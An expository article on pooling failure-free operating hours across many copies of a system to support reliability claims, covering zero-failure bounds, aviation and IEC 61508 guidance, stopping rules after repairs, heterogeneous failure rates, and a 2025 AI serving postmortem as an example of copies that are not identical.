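# Pooling operating experience across many installations and identical copies

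## What it means to add operating hours together

Pooling means adding up the operating hours and failures of many copies of a system and treating the totals as one record. Engineers do it for electronic parts, aircraft equipment and industrial software. For example, if 300 installations have each run a supplier's controller for 10,000 hours, about fourteen months, without a failure, the pooled record is three million hours without a failure. Engineers would usually conclude from this that the controller fails less than once in a million hours.

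The arithmetic is correct for a 95% confidence level, but it depends on assumptions that the supplier has not mentioned and may not have noticed. The easiest way to find them is to work through the addition step by step.

### Copies, rates and demands

A *copy* is one running instance of a system or program. An *installation*, or site, is a place or customer where one or more copies run, with its own settings, equipment and inputs. The supplier's installations have one copy each. The *fleet* is the set of copies whose experience somebody wants to count together.

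The *failure rate* λ is the expected number of failures per hour of operation of one copy. Some engineers use the term more strictly. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, uses "failure rate" only for parts that are not repaired, where it means the rate at which the surviving parts are failing at a given instant. It uses "repair rate" for systems that go back into service after each failure. If the rate is constant, either one is estimated by dividing total failures by total operating hours. Dividing hours by failures instead gives the estimated mean time between failures, 1/λ.

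Hours are the wrong unit for a system that spends most of its time waiting, so engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system handles one request for its function wrongly. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the household fuse as an example of a device that needs both this measure and an hourly one. A fuse carries current continuously, and it breaks the circuit on demand when the current gets too high. If the current never gets too high in ten years, those years provide evidence about how reliably the fuse carries current but none about how reliably it breaks the circuit, because no demand occurred.

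### Adding the records

Suppose that one copy fails at a constant rate λ, and that what happens in one stretch of time has no effect on what happens in another. Its failures then form a Poisson process, and the chance of exactly k failures in t hours is

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}$$

Now take two copies with the same λ, one running for $t_1$ hours and the other for $t_2$. They can produce k failures between them in k + 1 ways: none from the first copy and k from the second, one from the first and k − 1 from the second, and so on. If the copies fail independently, each way has a probability that is the product of two Poisson terms, and the total is

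$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{(\lambda t_1)^j e^{-\lambda t_1}}{j!} \cdot \frac{(\lambda t_2)^{k-j} e^{-\lambda t_2}}{(k-j)!} = \frac{\lambda^k (t_1+t_2)^k e^{-\lambda (t_1+t_2)}}{k!}$$

by the binomial theorem. The right-hand side is the Poisson formula again, for one copy running $t_1 + t_2$ hours. Adding a third copy repeats the step, and after 300 of them the fleet's failures follow a Poisson distribution with mean λT, where T is the total of all the hours. The individual running times have dropped out. As far as this mathematics goes, 300 controllers running for 10,000 hours and one controller running for three million are the same experiment.

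A record without failures has no useful point estimate, since zero failures over three million hours gives a rate of zero, which nobody believes. What it does have is an upper bound. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For a high enough λ that chance gets uncomfortably small, and the usual procedure is to fix a confidence level C and rule out every λ for which a clean record would have had a probability below 1 − C. Setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 1 - C$ and solving gives the *zero-failure bound*:

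$$\lambda \le \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{T}$$

The logarithm is 2.996 at 95% confidence and 4.605 at 99%, so the bound is about 3/T or 4.6/T. For the controller, 2.996 divided by three million hours is 0.9986 failures per million hours, just low enough to support the supplier's claim of one per million. At 99%, the same record supports only 1.5 failures per million hours, and the supplier would need 461 installations without a failure to support the claim.

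NIST inverts the bound, giving a lower limit on the mean time between failures. In its example, a system that runs for 800 hours without failing has, at 95% confidence, a mean time between failures of at least 267 hours. At that confidence level, the limit for a record with no failures is about a third of the hours run, which is less than people tend to expect. The handbook notes that the bounds are exact for one system or several, as long as each is repairable and tested for a fixed time.

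Here, 95% confidence means that if the controller's true rate were above the bound, the fleet would have shown at least one failure with a probability of at least 95%. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it more loosely as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. That is a Bayesian statement, so it needs a prior, a view of which rates were likely before seeing the data. With a flat prior over all possible rates, the two readings give the same number, because the distribution of λ after T hours without a failure is $T e^{-\lambda T}$, and 95% of it lies below 3/T. An assessor with good reason to expect good or bad software would get a different answer from the same three million hours.

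The bound also changes quickly once a failure occurs. With one failure in three million hours, NIST's table of confidence factors gives a 95% lower limit of about 632,000 hours on the mean time between failures, which corresponds to an upper limit of 1.6 failures per million hours. With two failures, that upper limit is 2.1 per million. After a single failure, the supplier would need about 4.7 million hours in total, with no further failures, to support the original claim again.

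All this applies to actual failures, whether or not anyone recorded them. Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect failure detection a condition of using the mathematics, including detection of failures that other failures mask. If each failure has an even chance of being reported to the supplier, reports arrive at half the true failure rate, and three million hours without a report support an upper bound of two failures per million hours instead of one. A single copy on a test bench has this problem too, but the person running it is in a better position to notice a failure than a supplier who waits for 300 customers to call.

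### Why anyone pools

The table shows how many failure-free hours are needed to support a claim. Its first three columns are Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for continuously operating functions. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) traces the same figures to Annex D of part 7 of IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. The last two columns are calculated by division.

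| Failure rate to show, per hour | Hours without failure, 95% | Hours without failure, 99% | Years for one copy, 95% | Copies at 10,000 hours each, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 | 30 |
| below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 | 300 |
| below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 | 30,000 |

The same multipliers apply to functions that operate on demand. Showing at 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand, $p$, is below one in ten takes 30 demands without failure, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand takes 30,000. These figures are slightly rounded. For $n$ separate demands the exact condition is $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives 29 and 29,956.

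The fourth column shows why pooling is necessary. A single controller would need more than 340 years to collect three million hours, and a product rarely stays in production for a tenth of that time. The hours can therefore only come from running many copies.

Makers of electronic parts routinely add operating hours together. Slides from NASA (2023) give the upper limit on the failure rate as −ln α/(nT), where α is one minus the confidence level, n is the number of parts on test and T is here the number of hours each part runs. In one example, 231 parts run for 1,000 hours each without failing, which gives 231,000 device-hours in six weeks. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 1.3 failures per 100,000 device-hours.

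Software vendors would also like credit for operating experience. In civil aviation this argument is called product service history, and the industry's software standard, DO-178B, accepts it as one alternative way of meeting its objectives. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in their *Software Service History Handbook* for the US Federal Aviation Administration, report that manufacturers want to use it so that they can reuse software from other industries, or from less critical aircraft functions, without developing it again under the full rules. They found the idea simple in theory but very troublesome in practice, because applicants struggled to measure past performance and to show that it was relevant. DO-178B has no rule for combining the histories of several copies. Its successor, DO-178C, also accepts service history, but in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic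 Hardware Service Experience*, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) still described its use as limited.

For systems with the strictest reliability requirements, even a large fleet may not accumulate enough operating hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, a typical requirement for life-critical aircraft controls. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a test would run for 1,141,550 years before the first failure with one copy, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli ruled out life testing for systems of this kind because fault-tolerant systems are expensive and a test budget seldom covers more than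 ten of them. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the same difficulty that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

In Butler and Finelli's column of test times, each tenfold increase in copies cuts the test to a tenth, because the formula assumes that hours from different copies can be added together. The same formula applies beyond 10,000 copies. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour at 95% confidence takes 30 billion hours without a failure. A million copies running round the clock would accumulate that in under three and a half years, and would match the controller's whole record in three hours. Fleets of that size were out of the question for flight computers but are ordinary for a popular program, so the assumptions behind adding hours together matter more now than when a large fleet had a few hundred members.

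### How a program can have a failure rate

This kind of reliability arithmetic suits *random hardware failures*, which come from physical wear or chance damage and affect one unit at a time. A capacitor dries out or a stray particle flips a bit in one controller, and the other 299 keep working. It is natural to describe such failures with a rate because the time of failure varies from unit to unit for reasons nobody can track.

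A *systematic fault* is a mistake in the design or code. It is present in every copy from the first day and causes failure whenever its trigger occurs. Hardware can also have systematic faults in its design, but all software faults are systematic. Butler and Finelli reasoned that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that software reliability is to that extent "meaningless". Running a program for longer neither adds faults nor removes them.

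Their way out was to look at what surrounds the program. The world feeds it a stream of inputs, and nobody can predict that stream exactly. Some inputs trigger a fault and most do not. If each input has the same small probability p of being one that the program gets wrong, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

$$1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

which is the exponential law of a constant failure rate, with λ = Kp. A control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 36,000 an hour. For such a program, one failure in a million hours means about one wrong output in 36 billion inputs.

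The randomness is thus in the inputs, and the program itself can be completely deterministic. Ladkin and Littlewood describe each input as one on which the program is either always correct or always incorrect, and they attach to the inputs a distribution, meaning how often each one arrives relative to the others. The probability of failure on demand is the combined probability of all the inputs on which the program is incorrect. Suppose a program fails on exactly two inputs, which make up three and five of every million that arrive. Its probability of failure on demand is eight in a million, even though its response to each input is fixed. This probability depends on the program's surroundings as well as its code. Someone who had only the code could, with enough patience, list the two bad inputs, but could not tell how often they arrive.

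Ladkin explains the same idea with an urn. Each execution of the program adds a ball labelled with its input, white if the program handled the input correctly and black if it did not. An input that arrives often has many balls. Drawing a ball at random and putting it back is then equivalent to picking a random execution from the program's operating history. A long run of white balls limits the proportion of black ones, whatever the labels are, so the bound holds for any distribution of inputs. A reliability expert was therefore wrong to tell a German standards committee that the figures in IEC 61508 hold only when all inputs are equally likely. The bound does require that the program start each execution from the same initial state and that somebody correctly judge whether each execution succeeded. Engineers still argue over how many real programs fit this model, because programs can remember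 earlier inputs.

If this picture is right, the same formula describes the failures of a program and a capacitor, but the randomness has different sources. Each capacitor ages in its own way, so 300 units give 300 separate histories of ageing. All 300 copies of a program share the same fault, and their failures are random because the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably.

### Five premises

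Ladkin and Littlewood had heard from safety assessors of a good many developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a safety level. In the scenario they describe, a client has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at the second-highest of the standard's four levels, for which 30 million hours would do at 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood's verdict is that the approach generally fails, because the conditions for the mathematics do not hold. When the hours come from many copies, the addition itself brings in five premises:

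1. The copies are the same system. The derivation has a single λ to estimate, and there has to be a single thing that λ describes. "The controller" in the supplier's claim may cover several software releases and more than one circuit board.

2. They all fail at the same rate. This is what allowed λ to come out in front of $(t_1 + t_2)$. It does not follow from the copies being identical, since a program's failure rate depends on its inputs and every site supplies its own.

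3. Their hours are independent evidence. The sum multiplied the probability of one copy's record by the probability of another's. That is legitimate only if, for any given λ, a clean record at one site leaves the chance of a clean record at the next site unchanged.

4. One hour is as good as another. Only the total T appears in the bound, so three million controllers that each ran for a single hour would support the claim exactly as well as 300 that ran for fourteen months. The hour after a restart counts for as much as the last hour of a year without one.

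5. A failure rate per copy answers the question that somebody is asking. A customer with one controller probably does want that rate. The supplier has 300 to look after, and at one failure per million hours should expect a failure somewhere in the fleet about every four and a half months. Someone whose worry is that all 300 will stop on the same afternoon needs a different number, and the rate per copy does not contain it.

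## When copies count as the same system

In its claim about "the controller", the supplier treats 300 boxes as one system, although they may run different software releases or have different circuit boards. Such a difference matters if it can make one box fail on an input that another would handle.

A definition of sameness follows from the way Ladkin and Littlewood describe software failure. Let $f(d)$ be the probability that a copy fails when it receives input $d$, and let $q(d)$ be the share of its inputs that are $d$. For a deterministic program, $f(d)$ is 0 or 1. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its values can lie in between. The copy's probability of failure per input is

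$$p = \sum_d q(d)\, f(d)$$

Two copies are the same system if they have the same $f$, meaning they are equally likely to fail on every input that either might receive. A difference in $q$ also changes the failure rate, but $q$ is a property of the site rather than the system.

The code version affects $f$, and so do the settings, the processor, the compiler that turned the source code into machine code, the connected equipment, and whatever is in memory when the input arrives. Nobody can check $f$ for every input of a real program, so an assessor can only list the things that might change $f$, find out which differ between copies, and argue whether those differences matter.

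### Identical code, different systems

Some critical software has a maintenance mode that gives engineers access to its internal data, and in which its normal function routinely fails. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on. The supplier knows the combination, but a customer may not. The supplier also reasonably leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating record, because nobody was relying on the program at the time. If the combination occasionally turns up in ordinary data at a new site, the program will enter maintenance mode and stop doing its job, and the customer could not have foreseen this from the old record. Ladkin and Littlewood use this case to argue that the inputs at the new site must have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, because here the two distributions differ at only a single point. The case also involves stored state, since once the mode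 is on, every later input goes to what is in effect a different program.

In their second case, a developer assured assessors that a moderately critical application did not depend on GPS. The application had no use for location data, the developer had deliberately avoided any dependence, and the code called no outside function known to rely on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Operating logs would not have helped, because nobody records whether a site has a GPS signal for a program that supposedly ignores it.

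The third case came from a colleague, Bernd Sieker. The Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. According to one story, somebody wrote code to set this memory to zero, after which the generator and important kernel functions that needed it stopped working properly. Copies of the correct kernel therefore start from different states, and something from the previous run can survive into the next.

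Engineers can sometimes pool operating experience from copies that store state. Some nuclear protection systems return to a fixed initial state after each demand, so earlier demands don't affect how they respond to later ones. A controller that detects a fast rise in temperature must store recent readings, but an engineer can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. The response then depends only on that input, as long as nothing else carries over from one sequence to the next. If a copy sometimes starts in a different state, Ladkin and Littlewood require the engineer to identify every such run and exclude it from the statistics.

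Mutuel and colleagues give a more practical set of comparisons for aircraft equipment. They start with the part number, which doesn't reliably show whether two units are equivalent. A circuit board with a different resistor gets a new part number even if it works exactly as before. A software library that reads its settings from a separate file keeps its part number when the settings change, because the file has its own number. They next compare how the units are connected, since using the spare of two redundant inputs may activate different software functions.

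They also compare the timing and range of the data. In one of their examples, a receiver checks for data every 20 milliseconds and declares a fault if the gap between messages exceeds 100 milliseconds. It has worked well with a sender that transmits every 40 milliseconds. A new sender transmits every 100 milliseconds, so a slightly late message is enough to raise a fault. Whether this is called a difference in connected equipment or in inputs, the operating hours with the old sender do not cover it.

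Such exclusions can shrink a record drastically. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine a program with 10,000 copies in use, only ten of them in conditions like those of the proposed application. If each copy has run for 10,000 hours without failing, the full record is 100 million hours, but the relevant part is only 100,000. The zero-failure bound rises from 3 failures per 100 million hours to 3 per 100,000. Their real example is the Ariane 5 launcher, which reused alignment software from Ariane 4. The software kept a function running after lift-off to suit a launch sequence no longer in use. An error in that function led to the launcher destroying itself. The software's good record on Ariane 4 had not been evidence about the Ariane 5 flight.

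### One model on three kinds of chip

People usually call two instances of an AI model identical if they have the same weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes what can go wrong when the instances share only their weights. Anthropic ran its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reached the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needed its own optimisations, and Anthropic had strict standards meant to keep answers equally good on all of them. Three bugs got past those standards in August 2025.

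The first was in the routing. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Although the model had the same name on every platform, the share in the worst hour was about 90 times Bedrock's peak and at least 40,000 times any share on Vertex AI.

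The second bug came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai script in the middle of the answer. It affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week, but only on the company's own service.

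The third bug affected how words were chosen on TPUs. The model calculates a probability for each candidate for the next word, and the software picks at random from the likely ones. Some of these calculations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so parts of the system could compute different likeliest words, and the likeliest word was sometimes excluded from the choice. Engineers added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had hidden a deeper bug in how the compiler handled a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest words. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic.

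With this last bug, the program's output depended on much more than its input. Errors appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code that reproduced the fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. For a user's request, the system's state included the number of other requests in the batch.

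Little of this showed in the averages. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. Anthropic published the share of misrouted requests but not how much worse the answers were, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a correctly routed request fails once in 1,000 and a misrouted one fails once in ten. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average is 1.8 failures per 1,000, but a user stuck on the wrong server has 100 per 1,000.

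The company's own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the tests were noisy. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. One remedy was to test quality continuously on the production systems.

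All this happened even though one company was responsible for the models and was trying to keep them equal. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, each host chooses its own chips, arithmetic precision and software for picking words. Nobody has to keep the hosts consistent with each other, so there is less reason to assume that $f$ is the same at all of them.

An AI agent also includes standing instructions, tools it can call, and often a memory of earlier work. The same weights may respond differently to almost any request if the instructions change. A million hours of operation by instances that could only read files are no evidence of how the same model handles permission to delete them. In a claim about an agent, copies are identical only if they have the same weights, serving software, instructions, tools and starting memory. If they differ, somebody has to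 argue that the particular difference is harmless.

A tester can support such an argument by sending the same inputs to two versions of the system and comparing the results. If a deterministic program gives the same output on two platforms for 30,000 inputs drawn at random from real use, then at 95% confidence the platforms differ on fewer than one input in 10,000. This takes as many trials as testing the second platform from scratch to that level, but much less work, because nobody has to judge whether the outputs are correct. The comparison is harder with a language model, because two instances that both work correctly will often word their answers differently. The tester then has to compare how often each instance fails over many repetitions, which requires somebody to judge the answers.

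### Hours from earlier versions

A fleet that has run for fourteen months has probably received updates. Some customers install a patch and others do not, so Ferrell and Ferrell conclude that the service history must be divided by version, and that only versions clearly similar to the intended one may count. They add that when a problem affects few customers, the supplier may fix it only for those customers, or not at all.

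In reliability growth testing, engineers run several prototypes at once, fix whatever fails and carry on. The basic rule in ReliaSoft's *Build Equivalent Single System During Reliability Growth Testing*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, is to add up hours from units with the same configuration, meaning the same fixes. In its worked example, four units run for 500 hours each and keep failing in the same way. The engineers install a first fix after 200 hours on one unit, 300 on the next, 400 on the third and 500 on the last. The four units therefore run 200 + 300 + 400 + 500 = 1,400 hours without the fix and 600 hours with it. A failure on the first unit 50 hours after its fix goes into the combined history at hour 1,450.

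Separating the hours before the fix from those after it matters even in this small example. Seven of the thirteen failures of this kind happened in the 1,400 hours before the fix, or one per 200 hours. The other six happened in the 600 hours after it, or one per 100 hours. If anything, the fix made things worse, which you can't see from the overall figure of thirteen failures in 2,000 hours.

Operating hours are also counted separately for each kind of failure. Two other kinds appeared in the same test, and the engineers installed no fix for either until hour 500, so for those kinds all 2,000 hours came from one configuration. An engineer can therefore pool an hour for one kind of failure and exclude it for another, provided that the kinds occur independently. Independence is harder to assume for an AI agent, because a new instruction aimed at one kind of mistake can change behaviour everywhere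 else.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, argued that discarding the hours from before a fix and counting again from zero is often less cautious than keeping them. The question came up over software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software's probability of failure on demand was below one in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. Under the proposal, if the software failed, the utility would have to remove the fault and repeat the same test on the repaired software as if it were new. The regulator considered this conservative because the utility would get no credit for the demands handled before the failure.

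But a fresh start also discards the evidence from the failure. An early failure may indicate poor workmanship or an unusually difficult problem, either of which could still affect the repaired program. Software given enough fresh starts will also pass eventually. If its true failure probability were exactly one in 1,000 and no repair succeeded, it would pass about one attempt in a hundred.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep every demand in a single record and assume that the fix leaves the software's failure probability $p$ unchanged. With a flat prior, the distribution of $p$ after $r$ failures in $n$ demands is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^{n-r}$. Testing continues until the probability that $p$ is below 0.001 reaches 99%. This takes 4,602 demands if none fails and 6,635 if one does, whenever the failure occurs. If it occurs on demand $s$, the repaired software has to handle another $6{,}635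 - s$ demands without failing.

They prefer a second rule, based on the probability that the software will get through a given number of future demands without failure. A 99% bound on $p$ leaves a 1% chance that $p$ is anywhere between 0.001 and 1, so the operator cannot tell from it how likely the next year is to pass without a failure. For comparison, they chose a target of a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands, which also requires 4,602 failure-free demands at the outset. A single failure raises the total to 9,229. The table shows how many further failure-free demands each approach requires after the first failure.

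| First failure on demand | Fresh start | Record kept, bound on $p$ | Record kept, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

With a bound on $p$, keeping the record is stricter only if the failure comes before demand 2,033. With the prediction rule, it is always stricter. The reason is easiest to see for a program that runs continuously. After $j$ failures in $t$ hours, and again with a flat prior, the chance of no failure in the next $t_0$ hours is

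$$\left(\frac{t}{t+t_0}\right)^{j+1}$$

Setting this equal to $1-\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives approximately

$$t \approx t_0\left(\frac{j+1}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Each failure adds $t_0/(-\ln(1-\alpha))$ hours to the total. This is about $t_0/2$ more than the original requirement, so even if the failure occurs in the last hour of the first test, the second test will be longer than the first.

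The choice of rule affects how many more hours the controller needs. If a failure occurs after 2.5 million hours and the supplier repairs the fault, a fresh start requires another three million clean hours. Keeping the record and using the 95% bound on the failure rate requires 4.74 million hours in total, or 2.24 million more. Three million clean hours also give a 95% chance that the fleet will run for its next 158,000 hours (about 22 days for 300 controllers) without a failure. To have the same chance after one failure, the fleet needs 6.08 million hours in total, or 3.58 million more.

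Both ways of keeping the record assume that the repaired program is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright do not assume that the repair made the program more reliable, because individual faults differ by orders of magnitude in how much unreliability they cause, and the one removed may have caused very little. They acknowledge that their model also ignores the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault. The assumption is tolerable for a small correction to a protection system, but hard to defend for a new release of an AI model with retrained weights, which may respond differently to almost any input. The old model's failures are still some evidence about the developer, but its failure-free hours should not count toward the new model's record, because the new model is a different system.

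The result also depends partly on the flat prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, restate the argument and then drop that prior. Their assessor gives only the probability that $p$ lies in each of a few ranges, and they calculate the worst prediction consistent with those probabilities. In one case they divide the ranges at one in a million and one in 10,000, and give each range the probability it would have under a flat prior. The target of 46 future demands then requires 46,861 demands without failure instead of 4,602. With one failure, it requires a total of 52,320 demands instead of 9,229.

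On these figures, keeping the record is no longer always the cautious choice. The failure adds only 5,459 demands to the total required, so if it occurs after more than 5,459 demands, the repaired software needs fewer further demands than it would after a fresh start. But if the upper dividing point is above about 2.2 in 10,000, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure is enough. A cautious assessor can calculate the requirement both with the record and from a fresh start, and apply the longer one.

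### What written guidance requires

The best-known formal guidance on operating experience is Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which offers "initial guidelines" for judging existing software. Ladkin and Littlewood found it sparse and sometimes misleading, and wrote their paper to improve on it. They point out that Annex D restricts its techniques to people competent in statistics but covers much less than a basic statistics course.

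The engineer has to show that the compiled program, on its actual hardware, is deterministic and has effectively no memory between runs. The chance of failure has to stay constant over time, and there must be very high assurance that nothing unnoticed in the surroundings has influenced the record. These conditions don't specify a number of copies, but every copy counted in the total has to meet them.

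Aviation guidance deals more directly with change. According to Mutuel and colleagues, an applicant under DO-178C must show that the software and its records were under configuration management throughout the service period. The applicant must also identify each change and assess whether it makes the earlier history inapplicable. Hardware differences need the same analysis. Code that was switched off during the service period must stay off in the new installation, since the record contains no experience of running it. Ferrell and Ferrell would count only installations on the same or similar hardware. They also found that the older DO-178B gave no grounds for restarting the count of service time after a major change, so applicants and authorities had to decide for themselves whether to do so.

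European guidance for bought-in electronic components, summarised by Mutuel and colleagues, gives figures for combining hours from different settings. For the most critical aircraft functions, a component needs at least two years of use and more than a million hours in aircraft or other safety-related applications. Alternatively, 100,000 such hours are enough if there are also ten million from elsewhere, such as banking or telecommunications. Ten million outside hours therefore make up for a shortfall of 900,000, or about eleven for one. At the next level down, the same ten million make up for only 90,000, or about 111 for one. Outside experience is, oddly, worth less where the requirement is looser, and the figures look more like round numbers chosen by judgement than calculated values.

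Mutuel and colleagues also think a fleet should have a minimum number of units in service before anyone draws statistical conclusions from it. They knew of no standard that sets this minimum.

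## Sites that fail at different rates

Identical copies can fail at different rates because each site supplies its own inputs. But the second premise of pooling is that every site has the same failure rate, a condition statisticians call *homogeneity*. The best-known counterexample involves aircraft air conditioners.

### Air conditioners that seemed to improve with age

In 1963 Frank Proschan published the flying hours between successive air-conditioning failures on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. Pooling the data from different planes made the failure rate appear to fall the longer a unit had run since its last failure. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), Proschan tested each plane for a trend over time, combined the results and found nothing significant. He concluded that each plane had a constant rate, but that "to each plane may correspond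 a different failure rate".

The proof is short. Pick one of the pooled intervals at random, and let Λ be the failure rate of the plane it came from. The chance that the interval lasts longer than $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\Lambda t}$ over the pooled intervals, written $E[e^{-\Lambda t}]$. The failure rate among intervals that have already lasted $t$ hours is then

$$h(t) = \frac{E[\Lambda e^{-\Lambda t}]}{E[e^{-\Lambda t}]}$$

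This is an average of the planes' rates, in which each plane counts in proportion to its intervals that are still running. Differentiating gives

$$h'(t) = -\left(\frac{E[\Lambda^2 e^{-\Lambda t}]}{E[e^{-\Lambda t}]} - h(t)^2\right) = -\mathrm{Var}_t(\Lambda)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the rates among the intervals still running. A variance is never negative, so the pooled rate falls for as long as those intervals come from planes with different rates.

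Suppose half the intervals between failures come from a plane that fails every 50 hours on average and half from one that fails every 150, and each plane's failure rate is constant. Just after a repair, the pooled rate is one failure per 75 hours. It falls to one per 106 hours among intervals that have reached 100 hours, and to one per 145 among those that have reached 300, because 98% of the intervals that last that long come from the better plane.

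The three real planes whose intervals later papers reprint differed by less than that. *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) lists 30 intervals for plane 7912, which add up to 1,788 hours, or one failure per 60 hours. *Improved estimation of positive powers of scale parameters of exponential distributions* (2026) gives six intervals each for planes 7907 and 7916, which failed once per 82 hours and once per 107. Both papers compared the intervals with an exponential distribution, which a constant failure rate produces, and found no significant departure. The 2026 paper shifted the distribution to start at each plane's shortest interval. With six intervals, though, a test would detect only a gross departure.

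Such a comparison also ignores the order in which the intervals occurred. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) plots the failures of all 13 planes in sequence. The failures get closer together over time on plane 7912 and further apart on plane 7913. The paper models plane 7913 with a geometric process, in which successive intervals tend to grow or shrink by a constant ratio. Combining results across planes can cancel opposite trends, so Proschan's test does not rule them out. His explanation of the falling curve still holds, because a plane whose rate drifts over the years also contributes a mixture of rates, but it is less certain that each plane had one constant rate.

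Pooling can even make units that are wearing out look as if they are improving. When each unit's failure rate $g$ can rise over time, the slope of the pooled rate is the average slope of $g$ minus the variance of $g$, both taken over the surviving units. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, proved an equivalent condition for a mixture of two kinds of unit. In one of their examples, 95% of the units have a failure rate of $20e^t$ and 5% have a constant rate of 1. At the start the average slope is 19 and the variance is 17, so the pooled rate barely rises. It begins to fall at $t = 0.0054$, when about 90% of the ageing units are still running. An engineer with only the pooled data might stop replacing parts that were rapidly wearing out.

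### One bad site in a hundred

An analyst can at least notice a falling curve, but a record with no failures has no curve and can hide a much larger difference between sites.

Suppose a supplier has 100 sites with 10,000 hours each. At 99 of them the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. At the remaining site, an input that is rare elsewhere is common, and the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The expected number of failures across all 100 sites is 99 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.599, so the chance of no failures anywhere is $e^{-0.599}$, or about 55%.

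If that happens, the supplier has a million hours without a failure and a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million hours. The bad site's rate is about 17 times higher than that bound. Its owner, relying on the supplier's claim, expects a failure at most once every 38 years but gets one about every 2.3 years.

The bound is nevertheless correct about something. The sum of independent Poisson counts is a Poisson count whatever the individual rates are, so the chance of a clean record is

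$$e^{-(\lambda_1 t_1 + \lambda_2 t_2 + \cdots)} = e^{-\bar\lambda T}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the sites' rates, weighted by their hours. The bound of $3/T$ applies to $\bar\lambda$ without any assumption of homogeneity. In the example, $\bar\lambda$ is 0.6 per million hours, comfortably below 3. The supplier goes wrong only in applying a bound on the average to each site.

A failure-free record limits the sum of the sites' failure rates, but not how that sum is divided among them. With a million failure-free hours spread equally over 100 sites, the bound allows every site to have a rate of 3 per million hours, ten sites to have a rate of 30 while the others never fail, or one site to have a rate of 300 while the others never fail. A site's own 10,000 hours would give the same limit of 300, so the other 990,000 hours don't lower the bound for the worst site unless somebody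 can argue that the sites are alike.

The average also depends on how many hours each site has run. Suppose the bad site is a new customer with only 1,000 hours. The chance of a clean record rises to 86%, and the average over the hours already run is 0.15 failures per million. Once that customer runs as much as the others, the average for new operation is 0.6, four times as high, although no site's failure rate has changed. Even the average applies to future operation only if the sites keep the same shares of the total hours.

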